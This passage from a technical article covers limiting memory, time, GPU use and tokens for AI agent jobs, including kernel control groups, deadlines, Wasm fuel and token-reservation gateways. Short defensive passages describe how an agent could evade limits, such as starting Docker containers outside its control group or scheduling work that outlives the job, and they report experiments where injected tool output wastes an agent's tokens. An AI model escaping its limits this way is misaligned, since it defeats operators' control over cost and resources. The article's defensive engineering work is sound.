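Past measurements are less useful than usual for setting these limits. Running times for the same task differed by a factor of 1.8 between runs. The number of tokens the model wrote had almost no relation to peak memory (correlation −0.14), so a token budget cannot replace a memory budget. Agents also repeated test runs in 85% of tasks with one model and 97% with the other, and memory could build up from one attempt to the next.

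Jobs rarely peak together, so a machine can hold more of them if they share memory than if each reserves its peak. As a rough model of the extreme run, suppose a job uses 185 MB most of the time and 4,060 MB for the other 2%. It averages about 263 MB, close to the measured figure. A machine with 128 GB holds 31 such jobs if each reserves its peak. If 300 jobs share the machine instead, they steadily use 55.5 GB, leaving room for 18 bursts at once. On average, six jobs are bursting. If bursts are independent, 19 or more coincide and exhaust the memory only about 0.001% of the time. With 400 jobs, there is room for only 13 bursts, and the machine runs out of memory about 3% of the time.

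Real bursts are not independent. A service that starts 300 jobs at nine o'clock will install 300 sets of packages at about the same time. The calculation also leaves out processor time and the memory that the operating system needs. Still, it suggests that an operator can set each job's limit near the highest peak, set its request much lower, and control the risk by limiting the number of jobs per machine. Staggering the starts would also make bursts less likely to coincide.

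### A limit for each tool call

Since almost all the bursts come from tool calls, Zheng and colleagues propose giving each call its own limit. Their prototype, AgentCgroup, substitutes a wrapper for the shell that runs the agent's commands. For each command, the wrapper creates a control group inside the job's group, moves the command into it, records the command's peak memory, and deletes the group afterwards.

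Before running a command, the agent may declare whether the command will need a lot of memory or a little, and the wrapper sets `memory.high` for that call to match. If the kernel kills the command anyway, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the output with the peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller. The declaration is only a hint, so a model that always declares a high need still can't exceed the job's overall limit.

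The third part of the design runs inside the kernel, as small programs that Linux can load while running (eBPF). When memory runs short, these programs slow down the less important jobs and then freeze them, so that the kernel doesn't have to kill anything. Zheng and colleagues argue that a monitor outside the kernel reacts too late, because it needs tens of milliseconds to notice a shortage and respond. This is less clear from their own figures, since even at 2.9 GB per second a job gains only about 145 MB in 50 ms. A margin of a few hundred megabytes would cover that, unless the whole increase arrives in a small part of the second.

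The preliminary test replayed the recorded memory use of three jobs, one high-priority and two low-priority, at 50 times the original speed. Their peak demands totaled about 1,233 MB, but together they were limited to 1,100 MB. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the low-priority jobs. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority job took 2.8% longer. AgentCgroup also reduced the 95th-percentile latency of the high-priority job's memory requests from 71 ms to 50 ms.

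This evidence is thin. The reported survival rates of 66% and 100% represent two out of three jobs and three out of three. The jobs peaked at little more than 400 MB, a tenth of the extreme case that motivates the design. The experiment used recordings, which cannot respond to a message by choosing a smaller test run, so it did not test whether agents adapt. The prototype also needed kernel patches that Linux had not yet accepted. Slowing a job down only helps if another job will soon release memory. A frozen job keeps most of the memory it already holds, so if every job needs its peak memory to finish, they can all remain stuck until one is terminated.

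An operator can get much of the benefit from an unmodified kernel, using the tree shown earlier. The group for tool calls has a limit of 3.5 GiB, which leaves 512 MiB of the job's 4 GiB for the harness. When a test run grows too large, the kernel kills only processes in the tools group. The harness keeps running with the conversation intact, reads the record of the kill in the group's `memory.events` file, and tells the model that the tests ran out of memory at 3.5 GiB and that it should use fewer workers. Each command should start in its own group, because memory that a process has already used still counts toward its old group after the process moves.

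Reserving memory for the harness leaves less for tool calls. The 4,060 MB run would have fitted within 4 GiB (about 4,295 MB) with 5% to spare, but its tool calls would not have fitted within 3.5 GiB. The operator can raise both limits or accept that a very large test run will sometimes fail. The operator can estimate how often that is likely to happen from the `memory.peak` file, which records a group's highest memory use.

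### What control groups miss

The largest gap in these limits is the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the computing for AI models. Heo's documentation lists no control group setting for GPU computing time. A newer setting, `dmem.max`, limits GPU memory as `memory.max` limits ordinary memory, but it works only if the GPU's driver reports its memory to the kernel. The documentation's example uses an Intel GPU driver. Linux can also deny a control group access to a device.

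This matters little to the repair service as long as the provider runs the model, but it does matter to an operator who hosts a model or whose agents run GPU programs as tools. A program with 1 GiB of GPU memory can still keep the GPU's computing units busy all day.

Operators therefore ration GPUs by controlling how they are assigned to jobs. Kubernetes treats GPUs as an extended resource, so a pod can request only a whole number of them, and the same one is not allocated twice. Kubernetes (2026) reports that version 1.37 has stable support for meeting these requests through Dynamic Resource Allocation, its newer system for assigning devices. This makes GPUs easier to assign but does not meter how a job uses them. For smaller shares, NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature can divide some data-centre GPUs in hardware into up to seven parts, each with its own memory and computing units.

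Assigning a job a whole GPU or a fixed part of one limits only its rate of computing, as `cpu.max` does for the CPU. In 30 minutes, the job can use at most 30 GPU-minutes on a whole GPU, or a little over four on a seventh of one. This limit does not work when many jobs share a model on the same GPU, because the model server does the computing for all of them and the kernel cannot identify which job each request came from. The operator has to count tokens for each job instead.

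Ordinary processes can cause the same problem. If a command sends a request to a program outside the job's group, the kernel charges the resulting work to that program. This commonly happens with Docker. An agent with access to the machine's Docker service can use it to start a container that runs outside the job's group and its 4 GiB limit. The sandbox should block access to such services, or the services should enforce their own limits.

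## Setting time limits and stopping the work

The CPU quota only slows the repair job, while the 30-minute limit ends it. That limit applies to elapsed time, as measured by an ordinary clock. A supervising program could instead measure CPU time, which is the time processors spend on the job, or count the steps the job executes. These measures can differ widely for the same command. The step counts below assume a core that executes 3 billion instructions per second.

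| What a command does for ten minutes | Elapsed time | CPU time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| waits for a server that never answers | 600 s | almost none | almost none |
| runs one busy thread | 600 s | 600 s | 1.8 trillion |
| runs eight busy threads under a 2-CPU quota | 600 s | 1,200 s | 3.6 trillion |

A limit on CPU time or steps bounds computation but doesn't stop a program from waiting forever, so every job also needs a limit on elapsed time. This limit bounds how long the user waits and how long the job holds its memory. Elapsed time is a poor measure of work, however, because a slow machine does less in 30 minutes than a fast one.

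A timer can also count time when no work is being done. During one operator's run of *AGIBenchmark*, a laptop slept with its lid closed for 41 minutes in the middle of a model request. The proxy recorded 3,228 seconds for the request, while the model server recorded 811. The limit was 3,710 seconds, so another nine minutes of sleep would have timed out a request that needed less than 14 minutes. Linux has one clock that stops while the machine sleeps (`CLOCK_MONOTONIC`) and one that keeps counting (`CLOCK_BOOTTIME`). Either is safer for a timer than the calendar clock, which can jump when the machine corrects it.

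### Why a cut-off works

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. The program would loop forever if the method predicted that it would finish, and stop if the method predicted that it would loop, so either prediction would be wrong.

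A time limit avoids this problem because the supervisor only has to check whether the program has finished. But any fixed limit will also stop some programs that would have finished a minute later, so choosing a limit requires estimating how long useful work takes.

### Counting steps with fuel

A step limit can stop a program at exactly the same place every time. An operator can set such a limit by running the program as WebAssembly (Wasm), an instruction format for programs that run inside a host program. If the operator turns on the step counter in Wasmtime, a widely used program for running Wasm, Wasmtime adds instructions to the compiled program that use up a supply of "fuel" as it runs.

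By default, Wasmtime deducts one unit for most instructions and none for a few that do little or no work. A loop of ten one-unit instructions can therefore run 1,000 times on 10,000 units. Instructions that handle data in bulk use extra units for each byte, page or element. Copying 64 KiB of memory uses 65,537 units, while adding 64 KiB to the program's memory uses two. The operator can change these amounts.

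According to Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution*, a program that runs out of fuel can either end for good or pause while the host decides whether to resume it. Programs start with no fuel, so if an operator turns on fuel counting and forgets to supply any, the program stops immediately. After a program runs out of fuel and ends, the fuel figure may be slightly wrong. The limit still holds, but an operator should not bill customers from that figure.

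The fuel count depends on anything that can change the program's execution path, but not on the machine's speed or load. Crabbox, a software project that uses fuel counts as measurements, keeps the Wasmtime version, input files, clock readings and random numbers fixed so that a count will repeat.

Counting every step, as fuel does, slows the program. Epoch interruption slows it less. It uses a shared counter that the host increases at regular intervals, perhaps every 10 milliseconds. The program checks the counter at the start of each function and on each pass through a loop, and stops once the counter reaches a set value. Wasmtime's developers estimate the slowdown at around 10%, and in some measurements programs ran two to three times faster with epochs than with fuel. They are also working on a faster method, which slowed one benchmark by 2.8%, compared with 14.4% for epochs. Both epochs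 and the newer method depend on elapsed time, so the same program may stop at a different point on each run.

Programs can also overrun an epoch deadline. An instruction that copies memory checks the epoch counter only once, before it starts, so the deadline cannot interrupt the copy. Copying 128 GiB at 10 GB per second would take about 14 seconds. Wasmtime's documentation recommends capping the program's memory, which also caps the largest copy.

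Neither fuel nor epochs can interrupt a program that is waiting for the host. In a developer discussion at the Bytecode Alliance (2022), the organization behind Wasmtime, a participant explained that a call to the host uses one unit of fuel unless the host deducts more. A program could therefore call a host function that sleeps for an hour and use only one unit. The host needs an ordinary timeout for such calls.

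Fuel is of little use in the repair service, because most test suites do not run as Wasm. It works better for small pieces of code, such as a function that an agent writes to filter a table, where a retry with the same input should always give the same result.

### Ethereum gas

Ethereum is a network of computers that run shared programs and keep a common record of the results. Many machines repeat each computation and must agree on the outcome. A timer would stop a long program at different places on different machines, so Ethereum counts steps instead, in units called gas.

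*Gas and fees*, Ethereum's guide for developers, explains the charges. Whoever submits a transaction sets a gas limit, and the network takes a base charge of 21,000 gas before any code runs. Each instruction has its own price, from 3 gas for putting a number into working memory to 22,100 for writing to a new slot in permanent storage. With a limit of 50,000, a transaction that writes one new slot finishes, and the sender gets back the unused gas, almost 7,000. With a limit of 40,000, the same transaction runs out of gas when it tries to write the slot. The network then undoes the transaction's changes but still charges for all 40,000.

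This is a reservation, like the one a carefully designed gateway makes for tokens, but it adds an undo step. Undoing works because the program can change only Ethereum's own records. The repair service can also discard a half-finished patch, but it cannot take back an email that a test has already sent.

Gas prices are meant to reflect the actual work of running each instruction, so they need revision as software changes. According to an early plan for Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade, in the archive Ethereum Improvement Proposals, execution time per unit of gas varied widely even among purely computational instructions. A later version in the same archive keeps those prices unchanged because faster software now runs the instructions quickly enough. It raises one surcharge for writing to storage from 2,800 to 10,000 gas, though the figures are preliminary.

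Such changes can break budgets set under the old prices. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) identifies a small number of programs that may fail, based on a replay of past transactions under the new prices. Raising the gas limit fixes most of these problems. An operator who changes Wasmtime's fuel prices should also rerun typical jobs and adjust their limits.

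### Deadlines within deadlines

Suppose the repair service allows two minutes for a model request, five minutes for a tool call and 30 minutes for the whole job. The shorter limits stop a stuck step while there is still time to try something else. The job still needs its own limit, because 40 model requests of two minutes each would take 80 minutes.

A timeout is a length of time, while a deadline is a fixed moment. If the harness gives every retry a new two-minute timeout, three attempts can take six minutes, but the job's deadline stays where it was. The harness should therefore set the deadline when the job starts and calculate each step's timeout from it:

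step timeout = min(step limit, time left − reserve)

The reserve is the time needed to stop the work and save the result. With three minutes left and a reserve of 30 seconds, a test run gets two and a half minutes instead of five.

If the step calls another service, the harness should pass on the remaining time. Otherwise a build server with its own ten-minute limit may keep working long after the harness has stopped waiting. Sending a duration, such as 150 seconds, is safer than sending a time of day, because the two machines' clocks may differ. Before the build server calls anything else, it can subtract the time it has used. gRPC, a common system for calls between services, can pass deadlines along this way.

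The harness may itself hang, so a supervisor outside the job's control group should time the whole job. On most Linux machines, the service manager systemd can do this with its `RuntimeMaxSec` setting.

### Stopping the processes

With a 30-minute deadline and a 30-second reserve, the repair job could stop as follows:

1. At 29:30, the harness stops making model calls and tool calls, so that no new work begins.
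2. The supervisor sends SIGTERM, a signal that asks a program to end, to the running command. The program can use the signal as a cue to finish writing a file and delete its temporary data, but it can also ignore it.
3. The supervisor waits for a grace period of ten seconds. Docker's default is also ten seconds, and Kubernetes allows 30. A grace period that starts only at the deadline adds to the overshoot.
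4. At 29:40, the supervisor sends SIGKILL, which a program cannot catch or ignore. Any file the program was writing may be left incomplete.
5. The harness uses the last 20 seconds to save the patch and report that time ran out.

SIGKILL ends only the processes the supervisor sends it to. If the agent started a web server in the background to test a page, the server can keep running after the command that launched it is killed. The supervisor could list the job's processes and kill them one at a time, but a process might start another after the supervisor makes the list.

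A job's background processes stay in its control group, so the supervisor can kill them with the rest of the job by writing `1` to the group's `cgroup.kill` file. The kernel then sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and the groups below it. According to Heo's *cgroup v2* documentation, the kill also reaches processes that start while it is under way, and processes cannot escape it by moving to another group. `cgroup.kill` gives processes no warning, so the supervisor must send SIGTERM first to allow a clean exit.

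In the tree from the previous section, the supervisor would normally kill the `tools` group, so the harness can still save the patch. If the harness is stuck, the supervisor kills the whole `job-17` group. It should then check that the `populated` entry in `cgroup.events` has changed to 0, because a process waiting on a faulty disk may take a while to exit even after SIGKILL.

An operator who may want to extend the job can freeze it by writing `1` to `cgroup.freeze`. Its processes stop running but stay in memory, and the supervisor can later resume or kill them. Freezing suits a job that has reached a CPU-time limit and needs a person's approval to continue. Elapsed time keeps counting during the freeze, so a test that measures it may fail when the job resumes.

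### What survives a timeout

Killing the job's processes does not stop work that the job started on other machines. If the test suite started a large database query, the database may keep running it after the connection closes. The harness should send a cancellation request if the service accepts one, and the service should have its own time limit in case the request never arrives.

A model call can also outlast its timeout. Some providers stop generating when the connection closes, while others finish the answer and charge for it. The gateway should therefore keep the call's tokens reserved until the provider reports how many it billed. Short timeouts can also be expensive. If the repair job's last call, with 44,000 input tokens, times out three times, the service may pay for 132,000 input tokens, or 13% of the job's token budget, and receive no answer.

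Scheduled tasks are easy to miss because nothing is running when the job ends. An agent might set the machine's scheduler to run tests every hour. The scheduler starts each run outside the job's control group, so `cgroup.kill` cannot prevent it. The sandbox should block access to the machine's scheduler, and the operator should delete the sandbox after each job. If the agent can schedule work with a cloud provider, the agent's credentials should expire with the job, and the operator should delete any schedules the agent created.

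A timeout can also leave the agent unsure whether an action took effect. If a request to publish a package times out, the package may or may not be public. *AGIBenchmark* tested a similar situation with twelve tasks in which an operation such as a booking returned an unclear reply. Agents reached the goal in 67 of the 180 runs where the operation had taken effect, but in only 14 of the 180 where it had not.

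In 235 of the 310 runs where the agent received the unclear reply, it neither successfully checked the affected item nor successfully retried. The fifteen models were small enough to run on one workstation or graphics card, and stronger models might check more often. Even so, when an action that changes something times out, the harness should return more than "timed out". It can tell the model to check whether the action succeeded before repeating it. It can also give each request an identifier, so that the receiving service can detect a repeat and avoid carrying it out twice.

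### Choosing how long to allow

The time limits in *AGIBenchmark* are long enough that hardware speed should seldom decide a result. The researchers based them on the slowest of the fifteen models, which read 363 tokens per second and wrote 6.9. They estimated how long that model would need to read its input and write all the tokens it was allowed, then multiplied that time by at least 1.5.

For a single request, writing the maximum of 16,384 tokens takes 2,374 seconds, and reading a full context of 32,768 tokens takes another 90. Multiplying the total by 1.5 gives about 3,700 seconds, close to the chosen limit of 3,710. The limit for a whole run was 22,440 seconds, a little over six hours.

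None of the 1,080 runs reached a time limit, and the longest took 5,983 seconds. The limits worked as intended, but a stuck request could have occupied a machine for an hour. Two of the faster models slowed to about 55% of their measured speed during the runs, for reasons nobody identified. A similar slowdown in the slowest model would have made it take 1.8 times as long, which could have pushed a long answer to its time limit.

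*Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev et al., 2026) gave agents 3,600 seconds for research problems in physics, astronomy and neuroscience. A single command could run for at most two thirds of that time, or 2,400 seconds. At the deadline, the harness stopped the agent and graded whatever submission existed.

Models varied widely in how often they ran out of time. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached the deadline in 15 of its 36 runs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in two of 36. Delays at the model's provider counted toward the one-hour limit, so the scores partly reflect how fast each provider responded.

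More time may have helped on at least one task. In an earlier pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, classified particle jets. Its mean score was 0.84 with the one-hour limit and 0.94 with two and a half hours, and its scores varied much less with the longer limit. There were only three runs with each limit. The longer runs also had twice the token budget and a different connection to the provider, so Avanesyan and colleagues do not attribute the gain to time alone.

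The two-thirds rule keeps one early command from using the whole hour, but a command that starts after 30 minutes could still run until the deadline. It would be better for the repair service to limit each command to two thirds of the time *remaining*. A test run that starts with six minutes left would then get four.

The method from *AGIBenchmark* can also give the repair service's 30-minute limit. If the model writes 50 tokens per second, forty answers of 500 tokens take 400 seconds. If forty tool calls average 20 seconds each, they add 800 seconds, bringing the total to 20 minutes. Multiplying that by a margin of 1.5 gives 30 minutes. Operators should replace these assumed speeds with measurements from busy periods, when both the provider and the sandbox are likely to be slower.

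### Having an answer when time runs out

How much work a hard stop wastes depends on how the work is organized. An anytime algorithm always has a usable answer and improves it for as long as it runs. For example, a chess program that searches one move ahead, then two, then three, can play the best move it has found whenever its time runs out. A contract algorithm is given its time limit in advance and schedules its work to fit. With a 20-minute limit, it might spend 15 minutes preparing and five producing the answer, so it would have nothing to return if it were stopped after 15 minutes.

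Contract algorithms can make better use of a known time limit, but the limit has to be correct. If the repair agent plans for 30 minutes, the harness has to subtract the reserve before telling the agent how much time it has, and should not shorten that time later. An operator who may need to stop jobs without notice is better off with an anytime method.

Running a contract algorithm repeatedly with doubled limits, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, and keeping the last completed answer turns it into an anytime algorithm. The worst moment to stop is just before a run finishes. If the supervisor stops the work just before the 8-minute run ends, almost 15 minutes have passed and the best answer comes from the 4-minute run. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 that this method needs at most four times as long as a single run with the right limit.

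Avanesyan and colleagues prompted each agent to create a valid submission before starting any long computation, and to keep it valid while improving it, so that a run stopped at any time would leave a usable result. An agent can still fail to follow this, since it is only an instruction. Of the 288 runs, 88 scored zero, though the records do not show how many of those lacked a usable submission.

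The repair service does not depend on the model to save its work if the harness saves the files after every round. The harness should keep whichever patch has passed the most tests, since the latest may be worse than an earlier one. It writes the patch to a temporary file and renames the file once it is complete, so a kill during the write leaves the previous copy intact. The harness should store the patch outside the sandbox so that it survives when the operator deletes the sandbox.

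## Capping tokens and calls at a gateway

The repair job's 30-minute deadline does little to limit its token use, because a harness that sends ten large model calls at once could use most of the job's 1,000,000 tokens within minutes. The service therefore relies on its gateway to enforce the token limit. How well this works depends mainly on when the gateway checks the job's total.

### What the gateway knows before a call

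Before a model call, the gateway has the whole request, so it can count the input tokens. The count has to cover everything the provider will bill, including the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation history. The gateway also needs the model's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), because different models split the same text differently.

The request can also set a maximum length for the answer, as with Anthropic's `max_tokens`. The gateway receives the actual token count only with the answer, in the usage report.

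The input count plus the output maximum is the most a call can use. *BOSS* (2026), which describes a way to sample several answers from a model and choose among them, builds a simple rule on this. If a job has used C tokens of a budget B, and the next call has p input tokens and an output maximum of L, the software makes the call only if

C + p + L ≤ B.

The answer cannot be longer than L, so the total is still at most B when the call ends, and the same is true for each later call. But as written, the rule is safe only for calls made one after another, because C includes only finished calls.

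### Stopping afterwards or reserving beforehand

The simplest gateway adds up usage reports as they arrive and refuses new calls once the total reaches the limit. Calls already running still finish, so a job can exceed its limit by nearly their combined usage. Suppose a job has 1,000 tokens left and the harness starts ten calls that could each use 92,000. All ten pass the check because the job is still under its limit, and together they can use 920,000 tokens, which puts the job 919,000 over.

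Reserving the most tokens each call could use, as the first section described, prevents this. Suppose a job has 100,000 tokens left and makes a call with 60,000 input tokens and an output maximum of 32,000. The gateway reserves 92,000 tokens, leaving 8,000, so it refuses a second call of the same size. The first call uses only 65,000 tokens, so the gateway returns the other 27,000 and the job has 35,000 left. That is still too little for the second call, but the harness could shorten the history and try a smaller one.

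*Token Budgets* compares the two approaches on a Claude Sonnet 4 agent that keeps retrying a failing step, with a spending cap of two cents. Three common agent frameworks limited only the number of steps. Two other setups, including the budget feature of the LiteLLM gateway, tracked spending but checked it after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 of their runs, while a program that reserved part of the budget before each call never did.

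The 30 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the model's randomness was switched off and the runs were nearly identical. In 160 further runs with varying randomness, the reserving program still never exceeded the cap and never refused a call it should have allowed. The reserving program's result follows from the arithmetic, so the experiment is mostly useful as evidence about the existing tools. An operator who switches on a gateway's budget feature should find out whether it reserves budget in this way.

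### Checking and reserving in one step

Reserving budget fails if two calls can check the balance before either has deducted anything. *Token Budgets* tests this with three simultaneous calls that share a budget of 60 thousandths of a cent. The program estimated each call at 31 thousandths, but each actually cost 23.

| How the program handled the budget | Budget | Calls that ran | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
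| checked the balance, recorded the cost afterwards | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| checked and reserved in one locked step | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| gave each call a third of the budget | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| gave each call a third of a larger budget | 100 | 3 | 69 |

In the first row, all three calls read the full balance of 60, and the budget overran in all 30 trials. A lock, which lets only one call use the balance at a time, prevented the overrun but also held back a call that would have fitted, since two calls would have used only 46. With fixed shares, no calls ran because each share of 20 was less than the estimate of 31.

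The paper's tool uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler can reject code that uses the same budget twice. This protects against a programmer forgetting the lock, but only within a single program. A busy gateway usually runs as several copies on different machines, and these copies need a shared database that checks the budget and deducts from it in one operation.

*Agent libOS* makes the same distinction between a preliminary check and a reservation. The check rejects a call that cannot fit within the budget, but sets nothing aside. The software stores the reservation durably before sending the call, so the reservation survives if the gateway crashes during the call. If nobody can establish what the call used, the design counts the full reserved amount against the budget.

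### How much to reserve

A reservation ties up tokens that the call may not use, which can block useful work near the end of a budget. In one test in *Token Budgets*, an agent had 40 small tasks and a cap of five cents. The software completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. The average task cost about 0.18 cents, but the software reserved about 1.04 cents, 5.6 times as much. The remaining 0.96 cents would have covered about five more tasks but was less than the reservation for one.

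Most of that excess came from estimating input tokens from the request's length in bytes instead of counting them. This method is fast, but the estimate can be too high or too low. For Anthropic's models, the worst undercount was a factor of 1.88, on requests with nested tool descriptions, so the software doubled its estimate to be safe. An exact count cut the reservation to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

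The delay is probably acceptable for the repair service, whose calls are large and take several seconds anyway. With an exact count and an output maximum of 4,000 tokens, the job's fortieth call would reserve 48,000 tokens and use 44,500. The gateway could also start with the fast estimate and count exactly only when a call wouldn't fit the budget by that estimate, provided the estimate never undercounts.

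When a call exceeds the remaining budget because other calls have reserved tokens, the gateway can make it wait for their unused tokens instead of refusing it. When the budget itself is too low, the gateway should return an error that the harness treats as final. Otherwise, the harness may retry the call until the deadline. Retry loops are the largest group in the paper's catalogue of budget failures, with 27 of 110 entries.

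### A ledger for the whole job

*Bounded Autonomy* extends reservations from single calls to a whole job. It assumes an attacker who controls what tools return, such as documents, database records and error messages, and who wants the agent to waste tokens. The attacker cannot change the gateway or its records.

A trusted program, the host, divides the job into a fixed set of subtasks before work begins. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but cannot add subtasks. When a subtask's prerequisites are complete, the host gives it a grant of tokens. The host checks completion against the state of the business system, such as an order record, so neither the agent nor a tool can unlock the next grant by reporting success. A subtask never gets a second grant, even if the agent retries it, restarts or changes its plan.

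Each model call then goes through four stages:

1. The gateway reserves the call's input tokens plus its output maximum from the subtask's account.
2. It records that it is sending the call, and sends it. If the outcome is unclear, the tokens stay reserved and the gateway does not blindly send the call again.
3. It settles the account from the usage report, returning what the call did not use. A failed call still pays for the tokens it used.
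4. It releases the result to the agent after checking it. The job may therefore pay for an answer that the agent never sees.

The ledger divides the job's cap, H, into five amounts:

H = settled use + reservations + subtask accounts + unassigned tokens + recovery pool.

With invented figures, a job capped at 1,000,000 tokens might begin like this:

| Step | Settled | Reserved | Subtask | Unassigned | Recovery |
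|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Subtask gets its grant | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| Call reserves 92,000 | 0 | 92,000 | 108,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| Call settles at 65,000 | 65,000 | 0 | 135,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| Subtask finishes | 65,000 | 0 | 0 | 835,000 | 100,000 |

Every step moves tokens from one column to another, so each row adds up to 1,000,000. Settled use comes only from reserved tokens, and a call cannot use more than it reserved. Since no column can fall below zero, settled use cannot exceed 1,000,000, however many calls run at once and whatever the agent does.

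The recovery pool supplies tokens to retry a subtask that runs out of tokens, gets stuck in a loop or hits a temporary fault. In the experiments, it held 10% of the cap and allowed at most three attempts per job. All subtasks share the pool, and only unused reservations from recovery calls refill it. If a failure released more tokens from the ordinary budget, an attacker could cause failures to obtain them. Each attempt starts from a new context that the host builds from verified facts, so text that the gateway has isolated as suspect does not carry over.

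### What the bound assumes

The proof holds only if the provider respects the output maximum and reports usage honestly. If a report shows more tokens than the gateway reserved, the gateway stops the job, but the bound has already failed for that job.

This can happen without any dishonesty. *Token Budgets* excludes reasoning models from its guarantee because some providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output maximum does not limit. An operator should check each model by setting a low maximum, asking a hard question and comparing the billed tokens with that maximum. The usage report may also be missing when the harness cancels an answer partway through.

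The other assumption is that every call goes through the gateway. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the platform holds the keys to the model provider, so the agent has no credentials for calling it directly. The operator also has to look for model calls made by components other than the agent. *Token Budgets* describes an incident in which a component that only observed an agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens in a single model call. *Bounded Autonomy* charges every such call, including calls for planning a recovery, to a subtask or to the recovery pool.

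### Results under attack

*Bounded Autonomy* tests the design on 127 customer-service and similar tasks with two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison agent had the same subtasks, tools and deadline but no token grants, gateway enforcement or recovery pool. Without an attack, the controls added almost no overhead. With Qwen, both agents completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task.

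The heaviest version of each attack gave these results with Qwen:

| Attack | Tokens without controls | Tokens with controls | Reduction | Success with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 KiB of padding in one tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| up to four 128 KiB messages that stay in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 43%, against 57% |
| up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 48%, against 43% |

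The saving in the last row is small partly because the attack was weak. Four false errors raised the unprotected agent's use from 179,400 tokens to 218,300, so removing all of the waste would have saved only 18%. A better comparison is the share of the extra tokens that the controls removed, which was about 96% for the padded result, 65% for the lasting messages and 29% for the false errors. The controls still did worst against the false errors, because a few extra calls look much like ordinary work and fit within a budget that allows for ordinary variation.

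The drop from 57% to 43% is harder to dismiss as chance, because it amounts to about 18 of the 127 tasks and DeepSeek's success rate also fell under the heaviest version of this attack. An attacker who can no longer run up the bill may still be able to make the job fail. The five-point gain under false errors is only about six tasks and could easily be chance, particularly as DeepSeek's success rate fell in the same test.

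Success also depended heavily on the recovery pool. Across all attack strengths, the system completed 55% to 64% of tasks with recovery and 21% to 31% without it. An operator who copied only the hard limits should expect results closer to the lower figures when under attack. The recovery calls used a fairly small share of the pool, between 19% and 39%.

The experiment ran with the whole system switched on, including its limit on the size of tool results, so it does not separate that limit's effect from the effect of the token budgets. The limit alone might account for much of the saving on the padded result.

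### Choosing the limits

A job needs a larger budget than the tokens it will use, because each call can start only if the remaining budget covers its full reservation, which is the most tokens the call could use. *Bounded Autonomy* calculates the budget a past run needed by adding each call's reservation to the tokens used before it. The largest of these sums is the smallest budget under which the run could have finished.

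The last call determines how large a budget the forty-call repair job needs. The first 39 calls use 955,500 tokens. With an output maximum of 4,000, the gateway reserves 48,000 for the fortieth, so the job needs a budget of 1,003,500 even though it uses exactly 1,000,000. Under the service's actual limit, the gateway would refuse the last call. With an output maximum of 32,000, the job would need 1,031,500.

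The system sets the grant for a subtask by taking the 95th percentile of this need over a set of training tasks. It then tests the figure on tasks left out of the calculation and adjusts it by roughly the 95th-percentile shortfall. Finally, it adds 2% and raises the grant if the first call alone would need more.

The method has no distribution-free coverage guarantee, meaning it does not ensure that a new, honest task will fit its grant with a stated probability whatever the pattern of demand. Some samples are also small. The airline training set had only 23 tasks, so the worst single shortfall sets the adjustment. The overall cap holds whatever the grants are, but a poor estimate will make the gateway interrupt more honest jobs or let an attacker waste more.

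The output maximum for a single call is easy to set too low. *AGIBenchmark* initially chose the most permissive of its candidate levels, but trial runs showed that this still cut off successful work by models that reason before answering. It therefore raised both output limits by one level, to 16,384 tokens per call and 98,304 per run, including reasoning tokens.

Of 1,080 runs, 23 still ended at the limit for the whole run, and 12 ended because the model reached the limit for one call before taking any action. Two of the fifteen models accounted for 17 of the 23, so a limit that is generous for one model can be tight for another. A truncated answer uses up part of the job's budget and may be unusable, whereas the gateway returns any tokens that were reserved but not used. It therefore makes sense to set the output maximum above the longest useful answer seen in trials, and to control the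 total through the job's budget.

*Bounded Autonomy* forbids lowering the output maximum near the end of a budget to fit in one more call. For the repair service, a lower maximum could be reasonable for a short closing message, but not for a call that has to write a patch, because a patch cut off halfway is useless.

### Counting different kinds of token

Providers usually charge more for output than for input, and much less for cached input. The weighted count in *Agent in a Bottle*, described in the first section, reflects this by counting an output token as two and a cached input token as a tenth.

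The weights change the size of a job considerably. Without caching, the forty-call repair job's 980,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens come to 1,020,000 weighted tokens. If the provider caches all the resent history, only 44,000 input tokens are fresh and 936,000 are cached, so the job uses 44,000 + 93,600 + 40,000 = 177,600 weighted tokens.

An operator who mainly cares about cost should take the weights from the price list. The repair service pays five times as much for output as for input, so an output token should count as five input tokens. Assuming cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the same job comes to 237,600 weighted tokens, or about 48 cents at $2 per million. The gateway should still reserve at the full input rate and return the difference afterwards, because the provider may no longer have the text cached.

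Using the same token weights for different models does not make their costs comparable. With a cap of 5 million weighted tokens, the average run in *Agent in a Bottle* cost $0.81 with GLM 5.3 Flash and $29.02 with Claude Opus 5, partly because the models used different amounts of the cap and partly because their prices differ. A service that can switch between models needs separate token weights for each.

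Raw token counts are a better guide to whether a prompt will fit in the model's context, and they stay the same when the provider changes its prices. A gateway can keep both totals.

### Limiting calls and the size of results

A cap on model calls is easy to enforce and catches many loops, but it limits cost only loosely. In a *Token Budgets* test with a spending cap of about half a cent, frameworks that counted only steps overshot the cap by as much as 1,395%. Avanesyan and colleagues allowed each agent 1,000,000 tokens and 200 messages, an average of 5,000 tokens per message if it used both allowances in full. An agent with a long history will run out of tokens well before messages.

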